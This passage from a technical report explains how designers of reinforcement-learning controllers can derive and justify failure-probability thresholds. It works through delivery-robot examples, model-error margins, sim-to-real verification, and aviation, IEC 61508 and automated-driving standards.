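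Le and colleagues first summarise the policy's recorded runs as a small graph, whose nodes each represent a group of similar states, and a model checker searches the graph for violations. Because the recordings may be incomplete, a second search starts from the riskiest states and pushes the agent into situations that the data barely cover. Both searches use a network, the risk critic, that estimates future safety cost. A switch uses the same critic and hands control to a fallback policy when the estimate for the next action exceeds a limit. To train the fallback policy, they first train an adversary that seeks out danger, then train a policy to behave as differently from it as possible.

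| Task | Violations found by search, no switch | With the switch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94 | 63 | 33% |
| Navigation | 86 | 57 | 34% |

Before the switch was added, the model checker found between 5 and 11 violations per task. Afterwards it found none, although the search still found 63 and 57. The model checker's graph contains only what the recorded runs showed, so finding no violations in it does not give an upper bound on the real system's failure probability. A designer who relied on the model checker alone would have wrongly concluded that the switch had solved the problem.

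The reductions are hard to translate into a failure threshold because the counts, like those from Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's search, are not failure probabilities. Le and colleagues also record a violation when the critic's estimate crosses a limit, not when a collision occurs. Since the same critic triggers the switch, a hazard that it underestimates would neither trigger the switch nor be counted. Le and colleagues report neither the reward of the shielded policy nor results for different limits, so a designer can't use their figures to choose a limit.

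The critic estimates a discounted total cost, so the limit isn't a probability either. If a collision costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in 20 steps has an estimated cost of 0.12. With a limit of 0.5, the fallback policy wouldn't take over until six steps before impact, which may be too late to brake. To enforce δ with the switch, a designer has to treat the switch and both policies as one policy and bound its failure probability by proof or by fresh test runs.

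Le and colleagues left the switch out of their third task, a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, also because of delayed effects. In that task, a series of doses that each looked harmless can lead to a dangerous fall in blood sugar. Le and colleagues leave the design of a shield that can anticipate such effects to future work.

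## How to derive a threshold from harm, exposure and uncertainty

In the worked examples so far, somebody had already chosen δ. Choosing it is hard partly because few people have a feeling for the difference between a failure probability of 0.001 and one of 0.00001. Most people do have a view on how many injuries a year they would put up with. The designer can start there and work back to δ:

1. Decide how many failures of a given severity are tolerable in a year.
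2. Divide by the share of failures that turn out that badly. This gives the total number of failures allowed.
3. Divide by the number of episodes in a year.
4. Subtract a margin for whatever the verification leaves out.

### From episodes to years and back

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots for 20 hours a day, in ten-minute episodes. The fleet completes 120,000 episodes a day, or about 43.8 million a year. A threshold of 0.001 on the probability of failure per episode allows this fleet an average of 120 failures a day, even though it sounds strict.

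If the company tolerates one serious failure a year and treats every failure as serious, δ is 1 divided by 43.8 million, or about 2.3 in 100 million. But a small robot moving at walking pace usually hurts no one when it bumps into something. If only one failure in 1,000 is serious, the company can tolerate 1,000 failures a year, and δ rises to about 2.3 in 100,000.

A designer would normally repeat this for each kind of harm and adopt the strictest result. The tolerated numbers and shares below are made up for illustration.

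| Harm | Tolerated per year | Share of failures that cause it | Failures allowed per year | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to goods or walls | 5,000 | 1 in 4 | 20,000 | 0.00046 |
| Minor injury | 50 | 1 in 50 | 2,500 | 0.000057 |
| Serious injury | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.000023 |
| Death | 0.01 | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.000046 |

Serious injury sets the threshold here, although death is the worse outcome.

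The share of failures that are serious also determines how much testing the company needs. To show a failure rate of at most 2.3 in 100 million at 95% confidence using only failure-free runs, the whole fleet would have to run for about three years. Showing a rate of at most 2.3 in 100,000 would take a little over a day. But the higher threshold assumes that only one failure in 1,000 is serious. To establish that by counting, the company would need to see 2,995 failures without a serious one, which would also take about three years at 1,000 failures a year. The company therefore has to get its evidence on severity another way, for example by driving the robot into an instrumented dummy at top speed.

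"One serious failure a year" is also an average. If failures are independent, the fleet has a 37% chance of no serious failures in a given year and an 8% chance of three or more. A company that wants a 95% chance of a year without a serious failure needs a threshold about 20 times stricter.

### Putting a price on failure

The procedure can't determine how much harm is tolerable. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the main grounds on which regulators decide this. One of them weighs the cost of preventing harm against the benefit, which requires putting a monetary value on failure.

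Once the harm of a failure is expressed in units of reward, the designer can loosen δ as long as the extra reward exceeds the extra expected harm. The best δ is where the two are equal, so the slope of the safety-performance frontier equals the harm of one failure. The delivery robot's frontier consists of straight lines, so its best δ is always at a corner. The fast route is best if the harm of a collision is below 211 units of reward, the exchange rate from the section on the frontier. The slow route is best between 211 and 6,000 units, and staying at the dock is best above that.

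To express the cost in dollars, suppose a unit of reward is worth $1 and the designer counts only deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. A statistical life adds up many small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. HSE stresses that its own figure, about £1 million in 2001, is not the value that society or the courts might put on a real person's life.

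The last column below adds the policy that brakes at the blind corner, which fails with probability 0.008 and earns 9.5.

| Share of collisions that kill | Expected cost per collision | Best choice without the braking policy | Best choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 | Fast route, δ = 0.02 | Braking policy, δ = 0.008 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 | Slow route, δ = 0.001 | Slow route, δ = 0.001 |
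| 1 in 1,000 | $14,200 | No trips, δ = 0 | No trips, δ = 0 |

The share of collisions that kill matters more here than the value placed on a life, although the latter looks like the most contentious input. When the official value was $9.1 million, the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) required analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Varying $14.2 million by the same proportions changes none of the choices in the table. A tenfold error in the share of collisions that kill does change them, and an error of that size is quite possible for a new machine.

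HSE lists two objections to relying on price alone: it leaves out ethical considerations other than the balance of costs and benefits, and it sets no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently profitable task could justify almost any δ. The calculation also offsets bruises to the people in the hall against the extra reward the company earns from the fast route. This is easier to defend if the company compensates the people it injures.

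A partial remedy, which HSE also describes, is to favour safety by requiring precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the designer triples the price of harm, the collision in the first row costs $426, and the best choice without the braking policy changes from the fast route to the slow one.

### Comparing with whoever did the job before

The designer can require the robot to be at least as safe as the porter or older controller it replaces, instead of pricing harm. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) mentions two such criteria for automated vehicles, a "positive risk balance" and the French rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (overall at least as good). The paper estimates risk by multiplying the crash probability in each traffic scenario by the crash's severity and the scenario's frequency, then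 adding up the results.

A comparison is easy to explain to the public and doesn't require putting a price on harm. But the total can improve while some people become worse off. Suppose a porter hits somebody on 10 trips in 10,000, whether the hall is quiet or crowded. A robot does so on 2 trips in 10,000 when the hall is quiet and 50 in 10,000 when it is crowded. If the hall is crowded on a tenth of trips, the robot's average is 6.8 in 10,000, about a third lower than the porter's. But people who cross the hall when it is crowded are five times as likely to be hit on a given trip by the robot as by the porter.

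Even a single collision poses different risks to those involved. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that the risk an automated vehicle calculates for itself generally differs from the risk to other road users, and argues that minimising the vehicle's own risk does not reduce the risk to each of them. For example, a 40-kilogram robot that runs into a child may injure the child without being damaged itself. A failure threshold avoids this problem only if the failure states include harm to people outside the machine.

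The number of deliveries also matters. If robots make delivery so cheap that the building orders three times as many parcels, the robot in this example causes twice as many collisions as the porter did, although it is safer per trip. The designer has to decide whether to compare collisions per trip or per year.

The comparison also assumes that the old risk was acceptable. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, identify this assumption behind a related approach, which accepts whatever risk remains once a system uses state-of-the-art technology. If the porters were careless because nobody had ever checked, matching them is a poor target. There may also be no reliable record of their failures, because a porter who grazes someone's ankle rarely reports it, whereas the robot logs every contact.

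### Limiting the risk to any one person

A third ground is that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, however large the benefit to others. HSE uses an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the upper limit for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them by others. It regards an annual risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups.

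To convert these limits into thresholds, the designer has to find the person with the most exposure. Suppose a porter works near five of the robots for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, and is therefore present for 52,800 episodes. If one failure in 200,000 is fatal and the porter is always the victim, the limits translate as follows:

| Annual risk of death | δ |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0038 |
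| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00038 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000038 |

The last threshold is about six times stricter than the 0.000023 derived from the fleet's yearly total, because the porter has far more contact with the robots than most people do. The first threshold is so loose that the fleet would cause about 166 serious injuries a year. A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit the total, so TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* treats individual risk and total effect as separate criteria with separate measures.

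HSE's figures rest less on principle than they seem to. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE first adopted the limit of 1 in 1,000 because it roughly matched the risk that high-risk groups already faced, so this limit is also partly a comparison. Actual risks are much lower, with HSE giving annual death rates of about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 389,000 for service workers in 1999/2000. A hotel that adopted the 1-in-1,000 limit for its delivery robots would be accepting almost 400 times the usual risk in its sector. HSE describes the figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

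HSE objects to individual limits mainly because in practice they often rest on unrealistic worst cases, such as the assumption that the porter is always the victim. The resulting safety measures then cost far more than they are worth. TU Delft likewise points out that rules can be too strict as well as too lenient.

Averages cause the opposite error by hiding high risks to some people. Between 1994 and 1999, the annual risk of death from gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million across the whole population, within the broadly acceptable range. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants at much greater risk. Similarly, a policy that is safe on average but always fails when it starts from one loading dock puts the people who work there at much greater risk. A limit on individual risk therefore fits Bacci and Parker's definition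 of safety, which applies δ to every start state, whereas a price on failure needs only the average.

HSE combines the grounds by treating any risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefit, and expecting risks between the two limits to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. A designer can do much the same by using the individual limit to cap δ and the price to decide how far below the cap to go. Comparing the threshold with the previous system's performance is a useful check, because a threshold that no human porter would have met is probably mistaken.

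### Subtracting a margin for model error

A proof that the failure probability is at most 0.01 is about a model of the environment. The designer can allow for differences between the model and the real environment if those differences have a known bound. One common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the chance of a wheel slipping is 0.0300 in the model and 0.0301 in reality, with everything else equal, the distance is 0.0001.

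Suppose the distance is at most η at every step, whatever the state. We can then imagine running the model and the real environment side by side with shared randomness, so that at each step they move from the same state to the same next state except with probability at most η. The chance that they separate within T steps is at most T × η, and if they never separate, either both fail or neither does. The real failure probability is therefore at most the model's plus T × η.

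For T = 200 and η = 0.0001, the margin is 0.02. This is twice the whole allowance at δ = 0.01, so even a policy that never fails in the model would not qualify. For the margin to use only half of δ, η would have to be at most 0.000025. It would take about 120,000 observations from a single state just to rule out, at 95% confidence, one unmodelled outcome with a probability above that.

Differences in the start states also add to the bound, but only once per run. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, derive a similar bound for expected cost. They average the mismatch over the states the policy visits in simulation instead of using the largest mismatch in any state. The same refinement works for a failure threshold, so the designer should measure the model's accuracy mostly in the states the robot usually visits.

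A budget for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Item | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Threshold from the harm calculation | 0.010 |
| Model error, η = 0.00001 over 200 steps | −0.002 |
| Difference in start states, at most 0.001 | −0.001 |
| Causes outside the model, such as a failed camera | −0.002 |
| Left for the verifier to prove | 0.005 |

If the agent can only mix the fast and slow routes, the best reward falls from 7.89 at a threshold of 0.01 to 6.84 at 0.005. The margins therefore reduce the reward by 1.05 per trip, which gives the designer an idea of how much a better model could recover. This calculation is impractical for the fleet's threshold of 0.000023. Allowing half of that threshold for model error over 200 steps would require η below 0.00000006, which is too small to measure.

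Total variation is also the wrong measure for some kinds of error. If the model predicts that the robot stops 1.000 metres from a wall, and it always stops at 1.001 metres, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, although the error is harmless. For small errors in position or speed, the designer needs a bound on the size of the error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes, for each state and action, a bound on how far a noisy system's average next state can be from a mathematical model's prediction. A verifier could then enlarge its regions by that amount at every step. The bound comes from data and holds only with a stated confidence, so the proof must include a β.

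*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a comparable result for expected cost. A policy trained to a cost limit d may exceed it in the real world by an amount proportional to the error in its estimate of real conditions. More real-world data reduces this error. Until the designer has collected enough, they can train the policy to a limit below d.

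### When a verified policy meets a different environment

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) show in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* that a certificate from one simulator may mean little elsewhere. They trained policies for a cart-pole and a four-rotor drone, beginning with a small region of start states and enlarging it in stages. At each stage, the policy had to pass a sampling test showing, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of runs violated a safety limit or fell short of a minimum reward.

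The first-stage policies had passed this test. In later deployment tests, the first-stage cart-pole policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole. On the drone, neither first-stage policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The final-stage policies had verified regions 6 times as large as the original for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the drone. They worked on the physical machines, even with a powerful fan blowing at them.

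Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer and is a practical sign that a policy is ready. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the region's size from that of the extra training that came with it, and a handful of flights is too few to show that the real failure probability is near 1%. But policies trained with noisy observations and actions generally behaved more steadily on the hardware, which suggests a simple precaution. A designer who can't measure η can at least verify the policy under deliberate disturbances and see how much of the margin they use up.

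Tangri and Calliess need no margin because their evidence comes from the real environment. A policy already known to be safe keeps running while a simulator trains a candidate to replace it. Their method, Dejavu, reweights the old policy's recorded runs to estimate the candidate's cost, and deploys the candidate only if an upper bound on that cost is within the limit. A bad simulator can't invalidate this test, but it tends to produce candidates that need more data to pass or never pass. If a candidate's cost is close to the limit, halving the gap between them can quadruple the number of real runs required.

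The experiments used a second simulation as the "real" environment and a training simulator that was made too optimistic on purpose. Dejavu stayed safe on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The guarantee assumes that the real dynamics never change and that no reweighted run exceeds a preset cap. If any runs exceed the cap, the bound errs in the unsafe direction. The guarantee also limits expected discounted cost, so a designer with a failure threshold would first have to convert between the two.

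### What the confidence parameter adds

In the statement "at most 1% of runs fail, with 95% confidence", the 1% is a limit on the robot's failure rate, while the remaining 5% (β) concerns errors by the test. A designer therefore can't add the two to get a failure rate of 6%.

A policy does harm through a false certificate only if it passes the test and then fails in use. The higher its failure probability, the less likely it is to pass. In the 299-run test, the chance that a policy passes and then fails on its first deployed run is at most 0.0012, whatever its true failure probability.

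Tangri and Calliess add that a policy can be safe even when its bound is false. If the threshold δ is 0.01 and the test gives an upper bound of 0.006 for a policy whose true failure probability is 0.008, the bound is wrong but the policy still meets the threshold.

β matters more for a fleet than for a single robot, because all 1,000 robots run the same policy. Ordinary failures are spread over the year, but a false certificate raises the failure rate of every robot at once. Since a smaller β is cheap in test runs, it makes sense to choose it with the whole fleet in mind.

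Each regular update also adds a chance of wrongly approving a policy. Dejavu fixes a total error budget for the fleet's lifetime, which in the experiments is 10%, with 2.5% for the initial policy and 7.5% for all later updates. In the basic schedule, the first update gets half of the 7.5%, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, so the shares never add up to more than 7.5%. When a candidate passes, Dejavu carries its share over to the next test. This is valid because a correct approval uses up no error, and after a wrong one the lifetime guarantee has already failed. Dejavu also sets the shares before it collects the data they apply to. A team that set them afterwards could give the largest share to whichever candidate came closest to passing.

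β covers only random sampling error. Errors from a wrong simulator, an unrepresentative mix of start states or a program that misses collisions need their own entries in the budget.

### Is zero the only acceptable threshold?

The fleet calculation gives some support to König and colleagues' view that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient in safety-critical domains. One of their cart-pole policies failed from 12 of 100 million start states. At that rate, a fleet running 43.8 million episodes a year would fail about five times a year. Few people would call the policy safe if each failure could kill someone.

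Such failures are also repeatable, because the environment and the policy are deterministic. A robot whose charging station puts it in a bad start state will fail every time it starts from there, and the average over random start states hides this. A proof that covers every start state doesn't depend on how often each one occurs.

But the proof holds only in its model, so once the designer allows for model error, every guarantee about a physical machine is probabilistic. Suppose one policy never fails in a model accurate to within η = 0.0001 per step, and another fails with probability 0.005 in a model accurate to within 0.00001 per step. Over 200 steps, the first policy's real failure probability could be as high as 0.02, while the second's is at most 0.007, so the guarantee of zero is the weaker one.

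Randomness can also make zero risk unattainable. If a motor fails to respond to one brake command in 10,000, a robot that has three chances to brake before a corner will fail at all three once in a trillion approaches. Starting to brake earlier lowers this risk, but the robot can eliminate it only by never approaching the corner. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) similarly argues that developers of vehicles for public roads can reduce risk to a tolerable level but can't eliminate it if the vehicles are to provide any mobility. It adds that regulation written with absolute safety in mind may leave developers legally uncertain or keep the technology off the road.

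Stopping isn't always safe. An automated vehicle that can't continue enters a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping, but *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that the vehicle is not necessarily in an acceptable state afterwards. A delivery robot that stops in front of a fire exit to avoid a collision blocks an escape route.

Requiring zero failures is still sensible for the part of the problem that the designer controls. The verifier could prove that the robot never collides unless the motor ignores two commands within ten consecutive steps. A 200-step episode contains 1,755 pairs of steps that close together, and if the motor ignores each command independently with probability 0.0001, both commands in a given pair fail with probability 0.00000001. The failure probability is then at most 0.000018 per episode, which is within the fleet's threshold of 0.000023 but leaves little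 room for other margins. The proof rules out every failure caused by the policy, so the threshold only has to cover hardware failures. The independence assumption needs checking, since a worn motor is likely to ignore several commands in a row.

Requiring a threshold of zero is therefore too strict as a general rule, but König and colleagues are right to distrust a small average failure rate. A positive threshold is easiest to defend when the remaining failures come from random events that the designer has measured, and much harder to defend when they come from particular start states that the policy always mishandles.

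### Fixing the threshold, and when to loosen it

The designer should write down δ and the calculation behind it before seeing any verification results. Suppose a team sets δ = 0.01, runs the 299-trip test and sees one collision. The data now support a bound of about 0.016 at 95% confidence. This bound is valid whatever δ is, so the team could decide that 0.016 is tolerable without making a statistical error. But a team that always accepts the bound it achieves has no threshold, and the harm calculation no longer protects the people in the hall.

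When δ is derived from the cost of a failure, it depends on which policies are available. At a cost of $142 per collision, the braking policy lowered the best δ from 0.02 to 0.008. A designer who uses this method can't know δ in advance, but can fix the cost of a failure and the rule that turns that cost into a threshold.

Loosening δ later is reasonable when one of the inputs has changed for a reason unconnected with the failed test:

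- If the company deploys 100 robots instead of 1,000, the same yearly total allows a threshold ten times higher, though the risk to a porter who works beside five of them stays the same.
- If crash tests on a new padded bumper show that one failure in 10,000 is serious instead of one in 1,000, the serious-injury row of the table allows ten times as many failures. The limit for death then becomes the strictest, unless the padding also prevents deaths, so δ only doubles, to 0.000046.
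- If engineers measure the floor's friction and halve the model error, they can return half of that margin to the verifier.
- If the failure states turn out to include harmless events, such as brushing against a curtain, the designer can remove those. The policy then needs a new analysis, because its old failure probability refers to a different event.

A team can test a change to the threshold by asking whether it would have made the same change if the policy had passed. A change made because the launch date is close fails this test. So does one made because a stricter policy earns less reward, unless the calculation included reward from the start. It also helps if someone who isn't responsible for the launch date has to approve the change.

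The same inputs can tighten the threshold, and companies have less incentive to notice when they do. If the fleet grows to 10,000 robots, δ for serious injury falls to 0.0000023, and a policy that met the old threshold may no longer be acceptable even if it has not changed. HSE expects regular reviews of tolerable risks for this kind of reason, and because new precautions become available and public expectations change. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licensing for adventure activity providers, although the historical risk of death was low. A company whose robot seriously injures a child may likewise find that one such failure a year is no longer tolerable, even if its original calculation allowed for it.

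## What safety-critical industries require of learned controllers

To choose δ without deriving it from scratch, a designer can look at industries that set acceptable failure rates decades ago. The most famous figure is civil aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Makers of industrial machinery use a scale of safety integrity levels. Engineers devised both for equipment that breaks, so neither applies directly to a neural policy, which can crash even when it works exactly as trained.

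### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft in the United States, explains in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. The document ranks failure conditions by severity and sets a limit for each class. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all braking, regardless of which combination of faults caused it.

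| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

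These figures are orders of magnitude. A calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still be accepted for a catastrophic condition, because component failure rates are rarely precise.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ began as a comparison with past accidents. An older European advisory text, *AMJ 25.1309*, put the risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes at about one per million flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, and that if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or one in a billion hours.

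The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. A policy that flew the whole aircraft could probably cause many of the hundred conditions. If it could cause 20 of them, their combined allowance would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so limiting the policy to 10⁻⁹ in total would be 20 times stricter than the rule. Allowing 10⁻⁹ for each of 1,000 separately listed policy errors would add up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the allowance for the whole aircraft.

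Manufacturers show that a catastrophic failure has a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by combining the probabilities of the faults that would cause it, because testing for the failure directly would take far too long. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present with probability 1 in 1,000, and the second fault needed for a catastrophe occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Multiplying them gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, and engineers can measure both factors.

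A designer might try the same with a neural policy and a monitor that overrides it. If the policy makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 hours, the monitor misses one mistake in 10,000, and the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is again 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if a tenth of the policy's fatal mistakes happen when low sun blinds a camera that both of them use, the pair fails about once in a million hours, a thousand times too often.

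Under a separate FAA rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent counts as a single failure. A policy and a monitor with the same blind spot would therefore presumably be unacceptable, no matter how low the calculated probability that both fail. The FAA also generally considers a purely quantitative analysis insufficient for failures classed as catastrophic, because the inputs are too uncertain.

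### Where aviation does without a number

The probabilities in the table mostly concern parts that fail, and engineers handle design mistakes differently. In a simple system, they can find the mistakes by exhaustive testing. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, and recommends development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process has to be more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse, but no one has to calculate the probability that a mistake remains.

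A policy that brakes too late while every sensor and motor is working has a design mistake in this sense. Its failure probability of, say, 0.02 per trip therefore measures something different from the 10⁻⁹ per hour in the table, even after trips are converted into hours.

The FAA also doesn't use probabilities where it can't define the situations they would refer to. It exempts emergency slides and lighting from the numerical rule because evacuations vary so much that nobody can say how likely each kind is. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. A designer who doesn't know how often a delivery robot will meet a child on a scooter could similarly require that the robot always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

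Aviation's treatment of averages is also worth copying. When a risk belongs to one phase of flight, the FAA has the manufacturer divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and causes a catastrophe in 5 out of a billion landings. The FAA's method gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is too high. Averaging over a ten-hour flight would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which looks acceptable. By the same logic, the delivery robot's failure probability in a crowded hall shouldn't be averaged over the time it spends in empty corridors.

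### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure rises. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains that the limits on the probability of failure are per demand for functions that act only when needed and per hour for functions that operate continuously. Functions needed more than once a year also fall under the hourly limits.

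| Level | Probability of failing when needed (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The hourly limit covers the whole safety-related system, according to Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*, so the sensor, the logic and the brake have to share it. A sensor that uses up the entire SIL 2 allowance leaves nothing for the other parts.

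Suppose the delivery robot has an emergency stop, separate from its policy, that cuts the motor when something is too close. Without the emergency stop, 2% of trips under the fast policy would end in a collision. A robot that makes 120 trips a day therefore needs it 2.4 times a day, so the hourly column applies. At the upper edge of SIL 2, the emergency stop breaks down at most once in a million hours. The fleet of 1,000 robots runs 7.3 million hours a year, so about seven of these devices would break each year. If nobody noticed until the robot next needed to stop, that would mean about seven collisions a year, compared with the 1,000 allowed in the previous section's harm calculation.

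This solution is incomplete because the SIL covers only failures of the stop itself, not cases where the stop works but the robot is already too close to avoid a collision. If that happens in one of every 100 cases where the stop is needed, the fleet has 8,760 collisions a year even when every component works.

According to itemis, a software company, the numerical values in the SIL tables apply to random hardware failures, and faults in the specification or the software "cannot be meaningfully assessed probabilistically". The standard addresses those faults by tying higher levels to stricter development methods, and it strongly recommends formal methods for the highest levels. The quoted claim is too strong for a learned policy. A fault in the network may be constant, but the situations that trigger it arrive more or less at random, so the policy has a failure rate that test runs can bound.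 The SIL tables provide no way to use that rate. Failing less than once in a million simulated hours isn't enough to make a policy "SIL 2", because the label also covers how people specified, built and checked it.

The emergency stop is still useful because it is simple enough to assess by the old rules and reduces how much anyone has to trust the network. As with a fallback switch, the designer has to verify the policy and the stop together, including the distance at which the stop intervenes.

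### What regulators ask of a learned component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in fitting machine learning into this system. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, outlines how an applicant might turn a network's test results into a probability for the safety analysis:

1. List the ways in which the network can fail, and choose metrics that capture them.
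2. Convert the measured performance into a conservative probability for each kind of failure.
3. Add a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between the network's errors on the data used to develop it and its errors on new data.
4. Work out how later processing changes the probability.
5. Look for regions of the input space where errors are concentrated, and restrict or redesign the system there.

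The delivery robot might use a network that misses 2% of people in test images, which the margin raises to 3%. The robot looks at three images in a row and brakes if it sees a person in any of them. If the errors were independent, it would overlook a person with probability 0.03³, or 0.000027. But three images taken within half a second are nearly identical, so if the network misses a person in the first, it will probably miss them in the other two. The true probability could be close to 0.03. In the related case of duplicated components, EASA warns that applicants should check that the errors are uncorrelated.

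EASA acknowledges in a footnote that the second step, relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis, is challenging and needs further investigation. The paper also notes that the error bounds are averages, so they can hide the bad start states that Bacci and Parker's definition of safety is meant to exclude.

For now, the most important rule restricts where learned components can be used. Aviation grades software and hardware by development assurance level, with A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic and B for hazardous ones. EASA stated in Issue 02 that it would initially accept learned components only if they contained nothing at level A or B, and that it would revisit the limit with experience. Under this policy, neural networks can't be used for functions that require a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the question of whether they can achieve it doesn't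 arise.

Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human is remote or absent. EASA took comments on this draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA (2026) also lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this proposal as a first step, to be followed by a second that would apply the generic framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA was still presenting Issue 03 and the November 2025 specifications as proposals, so a company that wants to certify a reinforcement learning controller for a European aircraft has no settled way to do so.

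Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) is similarly cautious, recommending that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined range of conditions. It adds that good system design can make the learned part less critical.

Newer documents cover road vehicles and industrial machines. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, sets out a process for handling AI safety over a road vehicle's life, from requirements and data to monitoring. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from the same year, is a technical report on functional safety and AI that describes properties, risks and methods but doesn't impose requirements. UL 4600 calls for the developer of an autonomous product to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. None of the three gives a failure probability that every learned component must meet,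 so a designer who follows them still has to choose δ and defend the choice to an assessor.

Few designers of reinforcement learning controllers have needed to do that yet. Curcio and colleagues did state a criterion, the 1% limit on bad runs in simulation described in the previous section. Even if each run lasted an hour, 1% would be ten million times aviation's figure for a catastrophe. The comparison shows how far apart the two fields are, though it is unfair in several ways, since a crashed research drone kills nobody and the 1% includes runs that merely earned too little reward.

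### Automated driving: as safe as whom?

Automated driving is the first field in which governments have agreed on worldwide rules for a machine that takes over a whole task from a person. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted common safety requirements for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. They consist of two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Canada, for example, must still write them into its own law before they can be enforced there, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

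The rules contain no δ. The January draft required a safety case instead of a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), and the simulators must meet strict credibility standards (UN News, 2026).

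According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft requires the safety case to show that the system is free from unreasonable safety risk and performs at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires its safety principles to aim for the level of "careful and competent human drivers".

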